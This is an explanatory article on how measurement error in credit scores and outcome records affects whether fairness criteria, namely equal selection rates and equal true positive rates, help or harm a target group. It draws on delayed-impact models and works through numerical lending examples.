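# How measurement error in scores changes whether fairness criteria help or harm the group they target

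## Scores, measurement error and the criteria compared

Lenders cannot see an applicant's chance of repaying a loan, so they usually decide by a credit score, which can be wrong. The *true score* is what an error-free measurement would give, and the *measured score* is what the lender has. The two can also differ when colleges admit students by test results or employers hire by assessments.

Average scores often differ between social groups, and so do the decisions based on them. A *fairness criterion* requires an institution to equalise some rate between groups, for example the share of applicants it accepts. It is normally meant to benefit a disadvantaged group, called the *target group* or group A. Group B is the comparison group. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) sort the many proposed criteria into two families. Criteria in the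 first limit the effect of decisions on disparities between groups, and criteria in the second limit the effect of characteristics such as race on decisions. The two criteria compared here, equal selection rates and equal true positive rates, belong to the first family.

### How a lender sets its threshold

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, describe the decision with a small model. Each applicant has a score $x$. The *success probability* $\rho(x)$ is the chance that a person with that score repays, and it rises with the score. The lender earns $u_+$ on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $u_-$ on a default, so its expected utility from lending to someone with score $x$ is

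$$u(x) = u_+\,\rho(x) - u_-\,(1-\rho(x)).$$

This is positive when $\rho(x)$ exceeds $u_-/(u_+ + u_-)$, the break-even probability. The lender breaks even at a 60 per cent chance of repayment if a default costs one and a half times what a repaid loan earns, and at 80 per cent if a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns. The score at which applicants reach the break-even probability is the lender's *threshold*. A group's *selection rate*, written $\beta$, is the share of the group that the lender accepts.

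Adding up over everyone gives the institution's total utility:

$$U = \sum_{j \in \{A,B\}} g_j \sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\tau_j(x)\,u(x).$$

Here $g_j$ is group $j$'s share of the applicants, $\pi_j(x)$ is the share of group $j$ with score $x$, and $\tau_j(x)$ is the probability that the lender accepts a member of group $j$ with that score. Because $u(x)$ does not depend on the group, the lender does best by accepting exactly the applicants with positive $u(x)$, which means one threshold for both groups. A higher threshold for group A would turn away profitable borrowers, and a lower one would add loans that lose money on average. In an earlier version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) defend the single threshold as a standard of fairness in its own right, because it holds people of equal risk to the same rule.

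The argument holds only if a given score means the same thing in each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this condition "matching frequencies", meaning that members of both groups with the same score succeed equally often. Real scores may not meet this condition. Corbett-Davies and Goel looked at COMPAS, a tool that rates criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, in Broward County, Florida. Women with a risk score of seven reoffended less than 50 per cent of the time, compared with more than 60 per cent for men with the same score. Women at seven reoffended about as often as men at five, so a judge who applied one cut-off to both would hold women to a stricter standard.

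Credit scores also show a gap of this kind, with default rates at the same score differing by race. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 scores from 2003, with default records by race, and found that a lender free to maximise profit would set a separate threshold for each racial group, at the score where 82 per cent of that group did not default. Liu and colleagues, working with the same data, point out that the gap may instead arise because the scores mismeasure one group. If so, correcting them would restore a single success probability for each score, and the lender would use a single threshold.

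### The three selection rules

Under *unconstrained selection* (MaxUtil in the technical literature) the institution maximises $U$ and faces no other requirement.

Under *equal selection rates*, or demographic parity, it maximises $U$ subject to accepting the same share of each group:

$$\sum_x \pi_A(x)\,\tau_A(x) = \sum_x \pi_B(x)\,\tau_B(x).$$

Under *equal true positive rates*, which Hardt and colleagues introduced as "equal opportunity", it maximises $U$ subject to $\mathrm{TPR}_A = \mathrm{TPR}_B$, where

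$$\mathrm{TPR}_j = \frac{\sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\rho(x)\,\tau_j(x)}{\sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\rho(x)}.$$

The denominator is the share of group $j$ that would repay a loan, and the numerator is the share that would repay and also gets one. The criterion compares how often the lender accepts people who would repay in each group, and does not restrict how often the lender accepts people who would default.

A made-up example shows what each rule does. Suppose 100 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for loans. There are four score levels. From lowest to highest, borrowers at these levels repay 20, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the time. In the same order, group A has 40, 30, 20 and 10 people at each level, and group B has 50, 100, 150 and 200. The lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 1.5 on a default, so it breaks even when 60 per cent of loans are repaid.

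| Rule | Whom the lender accepts from A | Selection rate, A and B | True positive rate, A and B | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained selection | the 70% level and above | 30% and 70% | 50% and 83% | 200 |
| Equal selection rates | the 50% level and above, and a quarter of the 20% level | 70% and 70% | 87% and 83% | 182.5 |
| Equal true positive rates | the 50% level and above | 60% and 70% | 83% and 83% | 192.5 |

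In every row, the lender accepts members of group B from the 70 per cent level up, and only the threshold for group A changes. With a single threshold, the selection rate is the share of a group above it, which is 30 per cent for A and 70 per cent for B. Likewise, the share of a group's good borrowers who are accepted is the share of them above the threshold. Unless the two groups' scores are distributed alike in the relevant respect, a lender can equalise either rate only by treating the same score differently in the two groups.

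A lender can meet either criterion by changing A's threshold, B's or both. It picks the cheapest way to comply, which depends on the sizes of the groups. In the example, group B is five times as large as A, so refusing profitable borrowers from B would cost more than making some loss-making loans to A. If A had twice as many applicants as B, the cheapest way to equalise selection rates would be to accept 40 per cent of each group. This would raise A's acceptance rate by ten percentage points and lower B's by thirty.

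The criteria also require different decisions whenever the groups differ in the share of members who would succeed (46 per cent of A and 69 per cent of B in the example). *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives the exact gap in selection rates that remains when decisions equalise both the true positive rate and the false positive rate (the share of would-be defaulters who get a loan). This gap equals the gap in success rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates. With the example's success rates, a lender that accepts 80 per cent of good borrowers and 30 per cent of bad ones in both groups would still have a selection rate 11.5 percentage points lower for A than for B.

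On real credit scores, the criteria can differ widely in what they cost the lender. Hardt and colleagues calculated that a lender with an 82 per cent break-even point would keep 99.3 per cent of its maximum profit with one threshold for all races, 92.8 per cent with equal true positive rates and 69.8 per cent with equal selection rates.

Thresholds that differ by group may also be unlawful. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *SFFA v. Harvard* bars colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues note. A federal rule of April 2026 restricts credit programmes that target customers by race or sex, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. That rule is being challenged in court, as Rouzer (2026) announced in October in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending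 Protections*.

### Four kinds of error

The analysis so far assumes that the lender knows each applicant's true score. Liu and colleagues write the measured score as the true score plus an error, $\hat{X} = X + e(X)$. The form of this error affects whether a fairness criterion helps or harms the group it targets. The examples below use a threshold of 620 points, a common cut-off for American prime-rate loans.

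Scores can be *too low for one group*. Suppose members of group A mostly rent their homes and pay on time, but the credit bureau doesn't record rent payments, so everyone in A has a measured score 30 points below their true score. An applicant with a true score of 640 then appears as 610, and the lender refuses a loan it would have wanted to make.

Scores can be too high for one group. Suppose the small lenders who serve group A seldom report missed payments, so measured scores in A run 30 points above true ones. An applicant with a true score of 600 appears as 630 and gets a loan, even though their chance of repaying is below the lender's break-even point.

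Scores can carry *random noise*. Suppose two members of group A have true scores of 640 and 600. Their credit files are thin, and chance events push the first score down by 30 points and the second up by 30. The lender sees 610 and 630, refuses the better borrower and accepts the worse one. The average of the two scores is still correct. Psychologists and statisticians measure this noise by a score's reliability, the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from true scores.

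The last kind of error affects the records of who succeeded but not the scores. A lender estimates $\rho(x)$ from past loans. If an earlier loan officer wrongly marked one in five of group A's repaid loans as defaults, then at a score where 75 per cent of A's borrowers repay, the files show 60 per cent. A lender that requires 70 per cent will refuse all of A's applicants at that score, even though it measured their scores perfectly. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) models this case by multiplying the target group's true success probability by a constant below one, and treats it separately from errors in the scores.

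Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same distinction, using the terms "label bias" (wrong outcomes) and "feature bias" (wrong inputs), and consider label bias much harder to deal with. Their main example is the use of arrests as a record of crime. If police arrest Black offenders more often than white offenders for the same act, a model trained on arrests will overstate the risk that Black defendants pose. When outcomes are accurate, a model that includes group membership can correct for feature bias by learning how the same input relates to the outcome in each group. They regard lending as a favourable case because failure to pay is what a lender wants to predict. Default may be the right outcome to measure, but the records can still be wrong if a clerk or servicer enters the wrong result.

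A uniform shift in scores preserves the order of people within a group, while noise scrambles it. If every score in group A is 30 points too low, a lender that lowers A's threshold from 620 to 590 accepts exactly the people it would have accepted with perfect information. If the scores are noisy, no threshold can restore the true order. Lowering the threshold admits a good borrower with an unlucky score of 610, but also some poor borrowers with the same score. Both fairness criteria work by moving thresholds, so in principle they can undo a shift but not noise. Wrong outcome records of the kind that Liao and Naghizadeh study resemble a shift in this respect. A lender that understates every success probability in a group by the same proportion still ranks the group's members correctly and errs only in where it sets the threshold.

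Real data can contain several of these errors at once. For example, a group with thin credit files may have scores that are both noisy and too low on average.

### Meeting a criterion and gaining from it

When the data contain errors, it is easy to confuse whether a criterion the lender imposed on the flawed data also holds on the true data with whether the target group gains. An audit of the rates answers the first question but may not answer the second.

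Liao and Naghizadeh study a lender that chooses thresholds from records that understate group A's success, and they check those thresholds against the true outcomes. Equal selection rates still hold, because a selection rate depends on who gets a loan and not on who repays. Equal true positive rates also hold, because when a random fifth of the group's repaid loans are recorded as unpaid, the repayers who remain on record have the same spread of scores as all its repayers. But the lender now underestimates group A's profitability and raises the thresholds for both groups, so fewer members of A get loans than under the same criterion with accurate records.

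Errors in the scores can also lead a lender to violate a fairness criterion without harming the group it targets. In the same study, when scores are too low for one group, the thresholds a lender derives from them generally violate both criteria when applied to correctly measured applicants. This violation does not show that the attempt harmed the group. A lender that raises A's selection rate from 30 to 50 per cent while B's stays at 70 has not equalised the rates, but it has made many more loans to A.

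Even when scores contain no error, satisfying a criterion exactly does not guarantee a benefit. Hardt and colleagues object to equal selection rates partly because an institution can comply by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. In the table above, equal selection rates give loans to ten members of group A who each have a 20 per cent chance of repaying, and eight of them are expected to default. Whether these loans leave the group better off depends on how much a default hurts the borrower and how much a repaid loan helps. Liu and colleagues show this with an outcome curve, which plots a group's average change in welfare against its selection rate.

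Corbett-Davies and colleagues conclude from cases of this type that fairness criteria can harm the groups they are meant to protect. Liu and colleagues agree, but add that the case for the criteria is stronger when an institution underestimates the target group, because unconstrained selection then accepts too few of the group's members. Underestimation is only one of the four errors, and there is no reason to expect the other three to have the same effect. For each error, the question is whether a lender that sees only measured scores and recorded outcomes leaves group A better off when it must equalise selection rates or true positive rates than when it maximises its own utility without that constraint.

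## What counts as helping or harming the group

Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it. Liu and colleagues use a one-step model, in which a lender makes one round of decisions, borrowers repay or default, and their scores change once. They stop after one round partly because changes in the wider economy may outweigh the lender's decisions over longer periods.

### The average change in a group's scores

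Write $\Delta(x)$ for the expected change in the score of a person who has score $x$ and gets a loan. If repaying adds $c_+$ points and defaulting removes $c_-$ points, then

$$\Delta(x) = c_+\,\rho(x) - c_-\,(1-\rho(x)).$$

The expected change in a borrower's score has the same form as the lender's expected utility $u(x)$, with the borrower's gains and losses in place of the lender's. It is positive when the chance of repayment exceeds $c_-/(c_+ + c_-)$, the borrower's break-even probability. In their simulations, Liu and colleagues use a gain of $c_+ = 75$ points for repayment and a loss of $c_- = 150$ points for default, so a loan raises the borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds.

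The average change for group $j$ is

$$\Delta\mu_j = \sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\tau_j(x)\,\Delta(x),$$

where $\pi_j(x)$ is again the share of the group with score $x$ and $\tau_j(x)$ the probability that the lender accepts them. The average covers the whole group, and people who get no loan count as zero. Most of the results also hold if $\Delta(x)$ is some other measure of well-being. For a college, it could be the effect of admission on a student's later career, which may be negative for students who enrol and then drop out.

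A lending policy causes *active harm* to a group if $\Delta\mu_j$ is below zero, meaning that the group's average score falls. It causes *relative harm* if $\Delta\mu_j$ is lower than under unconstrained selection, and *relative improvement* if it is higher. A group can suffer relative harm even if its average score rises, if the score would have risen more without the fairness criterion.

### An example with accurate scores

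The example below has five score levels and no measurement error, so it is a baseline for judging the effect of each kind of error. Group A makes up 10 per cent of applicants. The lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it breaks even at an 80 per cent chance of repayment. Borrowers gain 75 points if they repay and lose 150 if they default.

| Score | Chance of repayment | Share of A | Share of B | Lender's expected utility | Expected score change |
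|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −3.00 | −105.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.50 | −37.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.50 | +7.50 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.25 | +41.25 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.75 | +63.75 |

Loans to borrowers with a score of 3 lose money for the lender but help the borrowers on average, because a 70 per cent chance of repayment is below the lender's break-even point and above the borrowers'.

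Under *unconstrained selection*, the lender accepts everyone with a score of 4 or 5, which is 30 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B. The average change in A is

$$0.1 \times 63.75 + 0.2 \times 41.25 = 14.6.$$

Under *equal selection rates*, the lender has to find the most profitable common rate. Raising this rate slightly adds the next-best applicants from both groups, and doing so pays as long as

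$$g_A\,u(Q_A(\beta)) + g_B\,u(Q_B(\beta)) > 0,$$

where $Q_j(\beta)$ is the score of the next person in group $j$ once the lender has accepted a share $\beta$ of that group. At rates between 0.5 and 0.6, the next person in A has a score of 2 and the next person in B has a score of 4. The sum is $0.1 \times (-1.5) + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.075$, so the lender keeps going. Beyond 0.6 the next person in B has a score of 3, which makes both terms negative, and the lender stops. It accepts everyone in A with a score of 3 or more and half of those with a score of 2. The average change in A is

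$$14.625 + 0.2 \times 7.5 - 0.1 \times 37.5 = 12.4.$$

Under *equal true positive rates*, the calculation starts from the share of each group that would repay, which is 0.565 in A and 0.75 in B. Unconstrained selection reaches $0.54/0.75 = 72$ per cent of B's repayers but only $0.265/0.565 = 47$ per cent of A's. To reach 72 per cent in A as well, the lender must accept repayers who make up $0.72 \times 0.565 = 0.4068$ of the group. Accepting everyone with a score of 3 or more supplies 0.405. The remaining 0.0018 must come from people with a score of 2, half of whom repay, so the lender accepts another 0.0036 of the group. A's selection rate is then 0.504, and its average change is

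$$14.625 + 0.2 \times 7.5 - 0.0036 \times 37.5 = 16.0.$$

The lender could also close this last gap by refusing loans to some members of B, but that would reduce profit by 0.199 per unit of true positive rate, compared with 0.170 for lending to members of A with a score of 2.

| Rule | Selection rate, A | Selection rate, B | Average change in A | Lender's profit per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
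| Unconstrained selection | 0.30 | 0.60 | +14.6 | 28.3 |
| Equal selection rates | 0.60 | 0.60 | +12.4 | 25.8 |
| Equal true positive rates | 0.504 | 0.60 | +16.0 | 27.2 |

Equal selection rates cause relative harm to A, and equal true positive rates cause relative improvement. Neither criterion causes active harm.

### The outcome curve

The outcome curve plots $\Delta\mu_A$ against A's selection rate. To draw it, Liu and colleagues assume that the lender accepts people from the highest score down and picks at random among those at the cut-off if it can accept only some of them. They prove that if $u(x)$ and $\Delta(x)$ both rise with the score, no other way of accepting the same number of people gives the lender more profit or the group a better average outcome.

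The curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases. Raising the selection rate slightly adds people with score $Q_A(\beta)$, so the slope at $\beta$ is $\Delta(Q_A(\beta))$. Each further increase adds people with the same or a lower score, whose expected gain is no larger. In the example, the curve has five straight pieces, with slopes of 63.75, 41.25, 7.5, −37.5 and −105. It rises until the lender has accepted everyone with a score at which loans help on average, and then falls. Four selection rates divide the curve into regions.

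| Point on the curve | Meaning | Selection rate in the example | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained rate, $\beta^{\text{MaxUtil}}$ | what the lender chooses without a criterion | 0.30 | +14.6 |
| Best rate, $\beta^*$ | the highest point of the curve | 0.50 | +16.1 |
| Matching rate, $\bar\beta$ | the higher rate that only equals the unconstrained outcome | 0.54 | +14.6 |
| Harm threshold, $\beta_0$ | where the average change returns to zero | 0.78 | 0 |

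After its peak, the curve falls by 37.5 points per unit of selection rate, so it loses the 1.5 points it gained between the unconstrained rate and the peak once the selection rate rises by another $1.5/37.5 = 0.04$. It is still at +8.6 when the lender has accepted 70 per cent of A. Only people with a score of 1 remain after that, so the curve falls by 105 points per unit and reaches zero after another $8.625/105 = 0.08$. Lending to everyone in A would lower the group's average by 22.9 points.

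In the example, a criterion therefore causes relative improvement if it raises A's selection rate from 0.30 to a value below 0.54. A rate between 0.54 and 0.78 causes relative harm but not active harm, and a rate above 0.78 causes both. Lowering the rate below 0.30 also causes relative harm. Giving the target group more loans can help or harm the group, depending on how many more it receives.

### When unconstrained selection does no active harm

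Liu and colleagues assume that the lender is stricter than the borrower's own interest requires, so $u(x) > 0$ implies $\Delta(x) > 0$. With the linear formulas above, this holds when the lender's ratio of loss to profit, $u_-/u_+$, is higher than the borrower's ratio of loss to gain, $c_-/c_+$. In the example, these ratios are 4 and 2. The assumption is plausible for ordinary loans because a bank can lose the whole amount it lent but earns only the interest.

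Under this assumption, unconstrained selection can't cause active harm. The lender accepts only people with positive $u(x)$, and all of them have positive $\Delta(x)$, so the total can't be negative. The lender also stops at or before the best rate, so a criterion can usually improve on the lender's choice.

The assumption can fail if a lender loses little when a borrower defaults. A car dealer who can repossess and resell the car might lose only 0.2 on a default for every 1 earned on a repaid loan. In the example, this dealer would lend to everyone in both groups, and A's average score would fall by 22.9 points. Neither fairness criterion would protect A, because both groups would have selection rates and true positive rates of 100 per cent, which satisfies both criteria exactly.

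### How a criterion can select too many or too few

If the lender would otherwise select a smaller share of A than of B, requiring equal selection rates never lowers A's selection rate. Liu and colleagues prove that in this case, if A's unconstrained selection rate is below the matching rate, the requirement causes relative improvement for some range of population shares. Requiring equal true positive rates also causes relative improvement for some range of population shares, under a similar condition.

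Both criteria can also select so many members of the group that additional defaults lower its average credit score. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) calls this harm counter-intuitive. In the model, equal selection rates can cause active harm only if B's unconstrained selection rate is above A's harm threshold. The example doesn't meet this condition, because B's rate is 0.60 and A's threshold is 0.78.

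A more lenient lender, for whom a default cost 2 instead of 4, would accept scores of 3 and above, which is 50 per cent of A and 80 per cent of B. Unconstrained selection would then give A an average gain of 16.1 points, the best possible outcome. If A made up 5 per cent of applicants, equal selection rates would raise A's selection rate to 80 per cent and turn this gain into an average loss of 1.9 points, which is active harm. Equal true positive rates would raise it only to 70 per cent and leave an average gain of 8.6 points, which is relative harm but not active harm.

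Equal true positive rates are often a more cautious criterion than equal selection rates. Liu and colleagues prove this for the case where group A's scores have the same distribution as the other group's but are lower by a constant, and the chance of repayment rises linearly with score. If lending to everyone in A who scores above the group's average would still help A, then for some population shares equal selection rates cause active harm while equal true positive rates bring improvement. The reverse never happens in this setting, but it can with other distributions, so neither criterion is better for the target group in general.

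Requiring equal true positive rates can lead the lender to accept fewer members of A than it would with no criterion. In one version of an example by Liu and colleagues, 80 per cent of A score 5 and 20 per cent score 1, while 90 per cent of B score 5 and 10 per cent score 3. The chance of repayment is the score divided by six, and the lender breaks even at a score of 4. Without a criterion, it accepts everyone who scores 5, which is 80 per cent of A and 90 per cent of B.

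Group A is worse off, yet it has the higher true positive rate, at 95.2 per cent compared with 93.8 for B, because the members of A whom the lender refuses have such low scores that few would have repaid. To equalise the rates, the lender must either accept some people in B with a score of 3 or refuse some people in A with a score of 5. If A is the smaller group, refusing people in A costs the lender less, and A's selection rate falls from 80 to 78.75 per cent. This outcome requires large inequality within A, with many strong applicants and a minority who have almost no chance of repaying.

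Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* that requiring equal rates of favourable decisions or equal error rates often makes members of marginalised groups worse off, and can make every group worse off. Liu and colleagues prove that such harm is possible, but not that it is common. How often it occurs depends on the score distributions, what each side stands to gain or lose, and the sizes of the groups.

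### The size of the group

Because a lender complies in the cheapest way, it tends to make most of the adjustment in the smaller group. The condition for raising the common selection rate past $\beta$ shows where the balance tips. If the next person in A would lose the lender money and the next person in B would make it money, the lender continues as long as

$$g_A < \frac{1}{1 - u(Q_A(\beta))/u(Q_B(\beta))}.$$

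In the example, the lender's selection rate exceeds 0.5 only if A's share of applicants is below $1/(1 + 1.5/0.25)$, or one-seventh. By the same calculation, the rate exceeds 0.3 only if A's share is below one-third. Equal selection rates can therefore affect A in three different ways, depending only on its share of applicants.

| A's share of applicants | Common selection rate | Average change in A | Compared with no criterion |
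|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/7 | 0.60 | +12.4 | relative harm |
| Between 1/7 and 1/3 | 0.50 | +16.1 | relative improvement, and the best possible outcome |
| Above 1/3 | 0.30 | +14.6 | no change |

When A makes up more than one-third of applicants, the lender complies entirely by approving fewer members of B. B's selection rate falls from 60 to 30 per cent and its average gain from 31.5 to 19.1 points, while A gains nothing. In this example, the effect of requiring equal true positive rates depends less on group size. A's selection rate is 50.4 per cent if A makes up less than 11.5 per cent of applicants, 50 per cent if it makes up between 11.5 and about 35 per cent, and 30 per cent if it makes up more.

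Small minorities are thus the most exposed to over-selection. They are also often the groups that fairness criteria are meant to benefit.

### Results on real credit scores

Liu and colleagues tested their model on the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, which range from 300 to 850. They compared Black borrowers (18 per cent of the population) with white non-Hispanic borrowers (82 per cent). A borrower counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Because default rates at the same score differed by race, Liu and colleagues estimated repayment chances separately for each group.

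The simulation used two kinds of lender, one that loses 4 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan and one that loses 10 times as much.

With a ratio of 4, equal selection rates actively harmed the Black group by lowering its average score. Unconstrained selection and equal true positive rates had similar effects on the group, and neither caused active harm. With a ratio of 10, none of the three rules caused active harm.

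A criterion has more scope to help when the lender is stricter. Raising the ratio from 4 to 10 moves the lender's break-even point from 80 to 91 per cent. At both ratios the lender refuses some people who have a better than two-thirds chance of repaying and would benefit from a loan on average, but it refuses more of them at 10. In the constructed example, unconstrained selection at a ratio of 10 accepts only the 10 per cent of A with a score of 5, for an average gain of 6.4 points. Equal selection rates, which caused relative harm at a ratio of 4, now raise the share of A accepted to 30 per cent and the average gain to 14.6 points.

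The simulation uses real scores and repayment rates, but the changes of 75 and 150 points are assumptions. It also assumes the lender knows the exact chance of repayment at each score, whereas real lenders have to estimate it.

In *Supposedly Fair Classification Systems and Their Impacts*, Jorgensen, Black and colleagues (2022) tested whether the results hold for trained machine-learning models. They used the same credit data to generate 100,000 simulated people, about 12 per cent Black and 88 per cent white. They trained four standard types of model to predict repayment from score and race, and applied two algorithms that adjust a model to meet a fairness criterion with the least loss of accuracy. They kept the changes of +75 and −150 points. The table gives the range of results across models and algorithms.

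| Rule | Average change, Black group | Average change, white group |
|---|---|---|
| No criterion | 0 to +7.5 | +37.0 to +39.3 |
| Equal selection rates | −38.6 to −23.2 | +38.2 to +39.7 |
| Equal true positive rates | −16.9 to +7.5 | +38.2 to +39.7 |

Equal selection rates caused active harm to the Black group in all eight combinations of model and algorithm. This agrees with the simulation at a ratio of 4, and the losses were large. Equal true positive rates caused active harm in seven of the eight combinations, although they had caused none in the earlier simulation. In the eighth, the group's average change rose from 0 to 7.5 points.

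The lender's goal probably explains much of this difference. Jorgensen and colleagues used models optimised for accuracy, which counts a loan to a defaulter and a refusal to a good borrower as equally bad. A lender with that goal accepts anyone more likely than not to repay, including people with a chance of repayment between 50 per cent and two-thirds, for whom a loan does more harm than good on average. The lender is then no longer stricter than the borrower's interest requires, as had been assumed, and a criterion that raises the selection rate further adds mostly harmful loans. The Black group's smaller share of the population, 12 instead of 18 per cent, also adds to the difference.

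A criterion's effect on a group also depends partly on the algorithm an institution uses to implement it. With logistic regression, a common type of model, requiring equal true positive rates reduced the Black group's average outcome by 22.6 points under one algorithm and by 12.2 under the other.

### People who are refused

The model assigns no loss to people the lender refuses. This assumption favours unconstrained selection, which refuses the most members of A in the example. Liu and colleagues reply that a refused application may lower a credit score, but much less than a default does. The reply is reasonable for credit scores but weaker for welfare more broadly, since someone who can't borrow to repair a car may lose their job.

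They also show how to change the model. Let $\Delta_p(x)$ be the average effect of being selected and $\Delta_n(x)$ the average effect of being refused. The group's average change becomes

$$\Delta\mu_j = \sum_x \pi_j(x)\left[\tau_j(x)\,\Delta_p(x) + (1-\tau_j(x))\,\Delta_n(x)\right].$$

This is the original formula with $\Delta_p(x) - \Delta_n(x)$ in place of $\Delta(x)$, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the lender's decisions. The curve stays concave if the advantage of selection over refusal rises with the score. The earlier results hold if, in addition, unconstrained selection doesn't cause active harm.

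Which rule is best for A can depend on the size of the loss. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) adapts the model to include such a loss, and subtracts 50 points for each refusal in most of its runs on the credit data. The table shows the constructed example with losses of 10 and 50 points.

| Loss per refusal | Unconstrained selection | Equal selection rates | Equal true positive rates |
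|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +14.6 | +12.4 | +16.0 |
| 10 | +7.6 | +8.4 | +11.0 |
| 50 | −20.4 | −7.6 | −8.8 |

Equal selection rates become better for A than unconstrained selection once a refused applicant loses more than 7.5 points. They become better than equal true positive rates at 37.5 points, because at that level a person with a score of 2 does equally badly with or without a loan. If the loss is 50 points, any selection rule would cause active harm, including these three. Even the best selection rate, now 70 per cent, would leave A's average 6.4 points lower than before. When every rule causes active harm, that measure is little help in judging a policy, and the comparison with unconstrained selection is more useful.

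In some settings, refusal is always worse than selection. Valdrighi and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment that does no harm if it fails, for a disease that gets worse if untreated. The outcome curve then rises until the selection rate reaches 100 per cent, so selecting more of the group can't harm it. The case against generous criteria therefore depends on settings such as lending, where a failed selection can leave someone worse off than a refusal.

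### What a group average leaves out

A group's average score can rise while some members lose heavily. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the variance of outcomes and the effects on individuals to later work. The constructed example shows how much the average can hide. For every 1,000 members of A, the three rules have these results:

| Rule | Loans | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
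| Unconstrained selection | 300 | 265 | 35 |
| Equal selection rates | 600 | 455 | 145 |
| Equal true positive rates | 504 | 407 | 97 |

Requiring equal true positive rates raises the group's average change by only 1.4 points over unconstrained selection, but almost triples the number of defaults. The average rises because the gains of the 142 additional people who repay outweigh the losses of the 62 additional people who default. People who give extra weight to severe losses could reasonably prefer unconstrained selection here, even though its average is lower.

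The ranking also depends on the assumed penalty for default. If a default lowered a score by 172 points instead of 150, equal true positive rates would lose their advantage over unconstrained selection. If it lowered a score by less than 130 points, equal selection rates would cause relative improvement instead of relative harm. So small differences in average outcome, like those in this example, are weak evidence for or against a criterion unless the score changes are well established.

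Other measures of welfare weight these outcomes differently. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) proposes measures that account for risk, based on how people would judge a system before knowing their own position in it. Its experiments suggest that requiring a minimum level of this welfare often also limits inequality between individuals. A risk-averse member of A who didn't know their own score would give the rise in the chance of default, from 3.5 to 9.7 per cent, more weight than the group average does.

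*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) instead measures a group's utility by how many of its members receive a favourable decision. By this measure, equal selection rates are the best of the three rules for A, because they double its number of loans. The measure makes sense when being selected is nearly always good for the person, as with the medical treatment above. It makes less sense for loans, because it counts the 145 defaults as benefits.

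A lender's profits and its score on a fairness measure can both improve without the group gaining. Valdrighi and colleagues demonstrate this with an extreme case in which repayment and refusal leave scores unchanged and a default removes 150 points, so scores can only fall. They simulated a lender that cares about accuracy and gave increasing weight to reducing the rejection rate of the worse-off group. As the lender accepted more Black applicants, their average chance of repaying later loans fell. The lender's accuracy in the next round improved because more of the applicants it refused would have defaulted. The worse-off group's rejection rate also improved, even though the applicants' finances got worse.

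A measure based on true positive rates can mislead in a similar way. It counts a refusal as an error only if the person would have repaid. If being refused damages people's finances badly enough, some of them become unable to repay, and refusing them again no longer counts as an error. Valdrighi and colleagues show that when refusal lowers scores more than default does, a lender can do better on this measure by refusing more people.

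## Scores that are systematically too low

If a lender underestimates everyone in group A, it makes too few loans to the group, and a fairness criterion usually pushes it to make more. Liu and colleagues prove that underestimation lowers A's selection rate, and infer that both criteria therefore help in a wider range of cases. This inference needs assumptions that are not in the proof.

### Why the selection rate falls

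Write $\hat\pi_A(x)$ for the share of group A with measured score $x$. Scores in A are systematically too low if, at every cut-off $c$, the share of the group that reaches the cut-off is no larger on measured scores than on true ones:

$$\sum_{x \ge c} \hat\pi_A(x) \;\le\; \sum_{x \ge c} \pi_A(x).$$

Group A's scores are systematically too low when the error $e(X)$ is zero or negative for every member of the group. The lender measures group B correctly and takes all scores at face value.

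Let $\beta_A$ be A's selection rate when the lender sees true scores, and $\hat\beta_A$ the rate when it sees measured ones. Proposition 4.1 of Liu and colleagues covers each selection rule separately. For unconstrained selection and equal selection rates, it gives

$$\hat\beta_A^{\text{MaxUtil}} \le \beta_A^{\text{MaxUtil}} \quad\text{and}\quad \hat\beta_A^{\text{DemParity}} \le \beta_A^{\text{DemParity}}.$$

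The same holds for equal true positive rates under a further condition. The published version states strict inequalities, but these do not always hold, because an error too small to change any decision leaves the rate unchanged.

The proof compares the true score $Q_A(\beta)$ with the measured score $\hat Q_A(\beta)$ of the next person in line after the lender has accepted a share $\beta$ of group A. The measured score is never higher and often lower, so $\hat Q_A(\beta) \le Q_A(\beta)$. Expected utility rises with the score, so $u(\hat Q_A(\beta)) \le u(Q_A(\beta))$.

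Under unconstrained selection, the lender approves applicants from the highest score down until the next loan would lose money. If everyone in A has a score that is too low, the lender approves the same number of them or fewer.

Under equal selection rates, it keeps raising the common rate as long as

$$g_A\,u(\hat Q_A(\beta)) + g_B\,u(Q_B(\beta)) > 0.$$

The error lowers the first term and doesn't change the second, so the sum turns negative at the same or a lower rate. Because both groups share one rate, the error can also prevent members of B from getting loans.

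### The condition for equal true positive rates

Equal true positive rates need a separate argument because underestimation lowers both the numerator and the denominator of A's estimated rate. The lender underestimates how many of the people it accepts from A would repay, and also how many people in A would repay in total.

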